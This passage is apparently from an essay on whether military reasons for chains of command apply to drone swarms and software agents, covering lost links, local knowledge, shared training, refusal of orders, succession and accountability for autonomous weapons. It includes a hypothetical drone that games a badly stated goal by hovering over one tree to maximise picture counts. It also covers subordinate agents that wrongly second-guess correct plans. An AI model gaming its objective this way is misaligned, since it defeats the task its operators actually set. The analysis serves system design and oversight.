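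A local leader helps only if it can still reach its team when headquarters can't. Each leader's software would therefore have to run on one of the team's drones, because a leader running on a computer at the command post would also lose contact when the link breaks.

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, argue that drones shouldn't depend on a leader. They imagine a battle between two groups of 500 drones. One takes direction from a single operator or leader drone, which makes it vulnerable to a single failure. The other spreads control over many "leader nodes", which regularly compare information and decide together what to do next. They expect the second group to win, but they also say nobody has built one yet, and Bates runs a company that sells software for doing so.

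Their objection is strong against a hierarchy with one irreplaceable leader, but weaker against one that can replace its leaders. Joint decisions also need working links. Suppose twelve drones can change their plan only by majority vote, and a ridge separates them into groups of seven and five. The group of five can't change its plan until it regains contact with the others, but a leader in that group could give it a new plan at once.

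This reason holds for robots that work out of contact with their base. It mostly fails for software agents in the same data centre, which can exchange messages in a fraction of a second. Even for these robots, it supports local decision-making but not hierarchy in particular, because members of a flat group also make decisions locally.

### Local knowledge

A lower layer can judge better when it has local information, as in the example of the two teams choosing their heights. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) uses a similar point to defend layered command. It argues that software should condense field data as it goes up and send each unit only the guidance it needs. It cites research in which more information improved people's decisions up to a point and then made them worse, so a general who receives every video feed may decide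 less well than one who receives a good summary.

A soldier's local knowledge is partly experience that he couldn't put into a report, while a drone's consists of pictures and readings that it can send in full if the link is fast enough. Software can also use far more of this data than a human staff could. Matei and Reed report that one US system cut the time to process satellite images for strike recommendations from twelve hours to less than a minute, and that Ukrainian software searches thousands of video streams at once.

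Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) warn that such a complete picture could encourage senior officers to undermine the autonomy of lower commanders and might end mission command altogether. Matei and Reed acknowledge the temptation to micromanage but think careful design can prevent it. They propose ways to measure the flow of information but don't test whether commanders would refrain from micromanaging. The temptation matters less when both the superior and the subordinate are programs, because a planner takes over a drone's decisions only if the planner's designer allows it.

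The argument from local knowledge therefore holds in part for machines, mostly because of the two previous reasons. It justifies a local decision when the link can't carry the data in time or the supervisor can't process it.

### Fear, ambition and badly stated goals

Armies give superiors the power to watch, reward and punish because soldiers may be afraid and officers may care more about promotion than about the mission. This reason for a hierarchy does not apply to drones, which have neither fear nor careers.

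Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, reports an argument that machines make better subordinates. Fear, fatigue, anger and revenge have all led people to break the laws of war, while a well-designed machine could follow those laws whatever happened around it. Filler replies that consistency is not the same as morality, since a machine that never seeks revenge can't recognise mercy either. A program trained in cities might learn to treat as hostile some behaviour that is ordinary in the countryside, and it would then do harm there while working as designed.

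A machine can also pursue a goal that its designer stated badly. Suppose each drone's software maximises the number of sharp pictures it takes. In ten minutes, a drone can take 40 while flying along its strip, or 60 while hovering over one burning tree, so it hovers. The threat of demotion wouldn't change this. A team leader that maximises the team's total wouldn't change it either, because 240 pictures of four trees would score higher than 160 of the whole sector. A leader that measured the area covered would detect the problem.

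This reason, in its military form, does not hold for machines that share an owner. A weaker version holds if the superior judges the work by a different and better measure than the subordinate does, but an inspector with no power to command could do the same. Machines that belong to different firms may serve divergent interests, but then one firm may not accept another's command.

### Shared training and judgement

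Mission command works only if subordinates understand an order much as their superior meant it. Matei and Reed say mission command requires everyone from squad leaders to senior officers to share an ethos and a way of thinking about tactics.

Robert Bunker, a security researcher, doubts that machines can take part in mission command. According to the abstract of his paper *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020) in Small Wars Journal, he considers it "solely meant for human-to-human" use because machines don't feel love, fear, camaraderie or hate, and don't understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. AUSA, the US Army association that published the paper, quotes him as observing that no military theorist had armed robots in mind. He wants a full review of how such machines would fit into the doctrine.

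Bunker's list is most convincing for decisions about killing. A drone may not need a sense of honour to find out whether a road is open. A soldier needs courage to enter thick smoke because he wants to live, but a drone can be built without that desire. Integrity is harder to do without, since a leader needs accurate reports of failure from machines as much as from people.

The opposite view is that machines could share intent more fully than soldiers do. Two copies of one program, given the same order and the same information, will usually interpret the order similarly, whereas two officers from the same academy may not. But if one copy misunderstands the order, the other probably will too.

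The figures below illustrate both effects and are not published results. Each agent misreads 10% of orders. Independent agents make their mistakes separately, while perfect copies always make the same ones. Partly similar agents act as perfect copies half the time and independently otherwise.

| Outcome | Independent agents | Partly similar agents | Perfect copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve drones read the order correctly | 28% | 59% | 90% |
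| A drone misreads the order and its leader makes the same kind of mistake | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| At least two of three voting agents misread it | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |

Agents that are copies of one another do much better than differing agents when all of them have to act on the same understanding, but much worse when one is supposed to catch another's mistake. A leader that is a perfect copy of its drones catches none of their misreadings, and further ranks of copies above it would catch none either. Partly similar agents that vote will still get at least 5% of the orders wrong, however many of them there are.

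Shared training as a reason for hierarchy holds in part for machines, and copies of the same software can coordinate very well. A designer who also wants the leader to check the drones should give the leader different software from theirs, or at least different information, such as the operator's original words.

### Questioning and refusing orders

Armies need obedience, but they also need soldiers who will refuse a criminal order or report a crime. Schieman recalls the case of Justin Watt, a young private in Iraq who learned second-hand that soldiers from his unit had murdered an Iraqi family. Watt reported them even though he was serving alongside them. His battalion commander was angry about gaps in the report and said Watt was lucky not to face charges himself.

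Watt's case supports having judgement at the bottom of a hierarchy and a way to report around an immediate superior. It is fairly easy to give a machine such a reporting route. For example, a drone could warn the planner whenever its team leader's orders contradicted the operator's. Machines can also refuse anything on a fixed list, such as leaving their sector, but they are much less reliable at recognising a wrong that isn't on it.

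A subordinate that questions too much can also do harm. *OptAgent* describes runs in which a strong orchestrator made a correct plan, but weaker specialist agents worked it out again and got it wrong.

Suppose 95 of a planner's 100 orders are right. A team leader objects to half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, to a tenth of the right ones. On average, it makes 12 objections, 9.5 of them mistaken. If it could replace every order it doubted with a worse one, it would spoil 9.5 good orders to stop 2.5 bad ones. But if each objection only triggers a check, and a check loses 1 unit while a bad order loses 100, the objections prevent a loss of 250 units and add a loss of 12. This assumes that the check finds the error, which it may not if the checker is a copy of the planner.

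The duty to question therefore holds for machines as a safeguard, provided that checking an objection takes little effort. It does not hold as a moral duty, because a drone cannot be blamed for staying silent. A right to refuse makes sense mainly for a few limits that the designer can define exactly.

### Replacing a lost leader

Ranks determine who takes over when a military leader is killed. In Matei and Reed's account of mission command, the successor must immediately understand the purpose of the mission and carry on without disruption. People need years of training to do this, but it is easier for machines. If a team's lead drone sends its current plan to another drone every ten seconds, that drone will have missed at most ten seconds of decisions when it takes over.

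The replacement may have the same weaknesses, though. If a corrupted wind reading crashes the leader's program, the next drone will run the same program on the same reading, which will crash it again. An army's second-in-command is a different person, and so less likely to fail in the same way as the commander. A backup leader with simpler software that only brings the drones home might be safer than an exact copy.

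Succession is not a reason to have a hierarchy, because only a group with leaders needs to replace them. The groups that Bates and Quick propose would keep working without appointing a new leader. A hierarchy chosen for other reasons still needs a way to replace its leaders, and machines can do this faster than armies can.

### Someone to hold to account

A chain of command also identifies people who must answer for what their subordinates do. Philosophers disagree about whether this still works when the subordinate is a machine. The best-known sceptic is Robert Sparrow, whose argument Schieman sets out roughly as follows:

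1. If an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does.
2. A machine can't be justly held accountable either.
3. If an autonomous weapon kills unjustly, then, nobody is responsible.
4. A just war requires that somebody be responsible for unjust killing.
5. Autonomous weapons are therefore unacceptable.

Schieman rejects the first step. Soldiers make choices, but they fight for a political community's aims and under commanders, so responsibility in war is always shared. If autonomy removed everyone else's responsibility, no soldier would ever have acted autonomously. International law also holds commanders responsible for crimes they had enough information to foresee but didn't take all feasible steps to prevent.

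Steven Green, one of the soldiers Watt reported, had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was guilty of murder, but Schieman argues that his superiors were also to blame for leaving him armed and on duty. In the same way, a commander who sends out a machine that can't make moral distinctions must restrict it to places and times where it is unlikely to have to make them.

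Filler agrees that any gap in accountability comes from an institution's choices, not the technology. A US Navy captain is responsible for a collision even if she was asleep when it happened, and commanders likewise remain responsible for tasks they delegate to machines. Detailed logs can help establish what a commander knew, but a log can't be held accountable. Filler also warns of a "moral car wash", in which leaders treat a computer's recommendation as if it had made the decision for them. The blame may then fall on junior operators who had no practical way to intervene.

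The weak point in Schieman's reply is that Green gave many warnings, whereas a machine might pass every test and then fail in a way nobody could have expected. Its commander would then have had no information to act on, and blaming her seems unfair. Schieman admits that command can be unfair in this way and accepts it. Filler answers that nobody should use a system whose behaviour they can't reasonably predict. This rule covers machines known to be unpredictable, but not those that people wrongly believe they understand. The two replies therefore make Sparrow's gap much smaller but don't close it.

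Accountability is a good reason for a chain of command among people. For machines, it requires that each one have a person above it with the authority and a realistic chance to prevent it from causing harm. It doesn't justify extra ranks of machines, because a program that leads a team of drones can't be held accountable for what they do. One operator could be accountable for twelve drones with no ranks among them if she set their limits and could recall them.

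Outside the armed forces, a single chain of command may not be enough to answer for what a machine does. An army trains its soldiers, judges what they are fit for and sends them into action, so one set of commanders can answer for all three. A fire service decides where its drones fly, but the manufacturer writes their software and may change it later. If a drone turns and hits a helicopter after an update, the head of the fire service can explain the decision to send it into the smoke, but only someone at the manufacturer can explain the turn.
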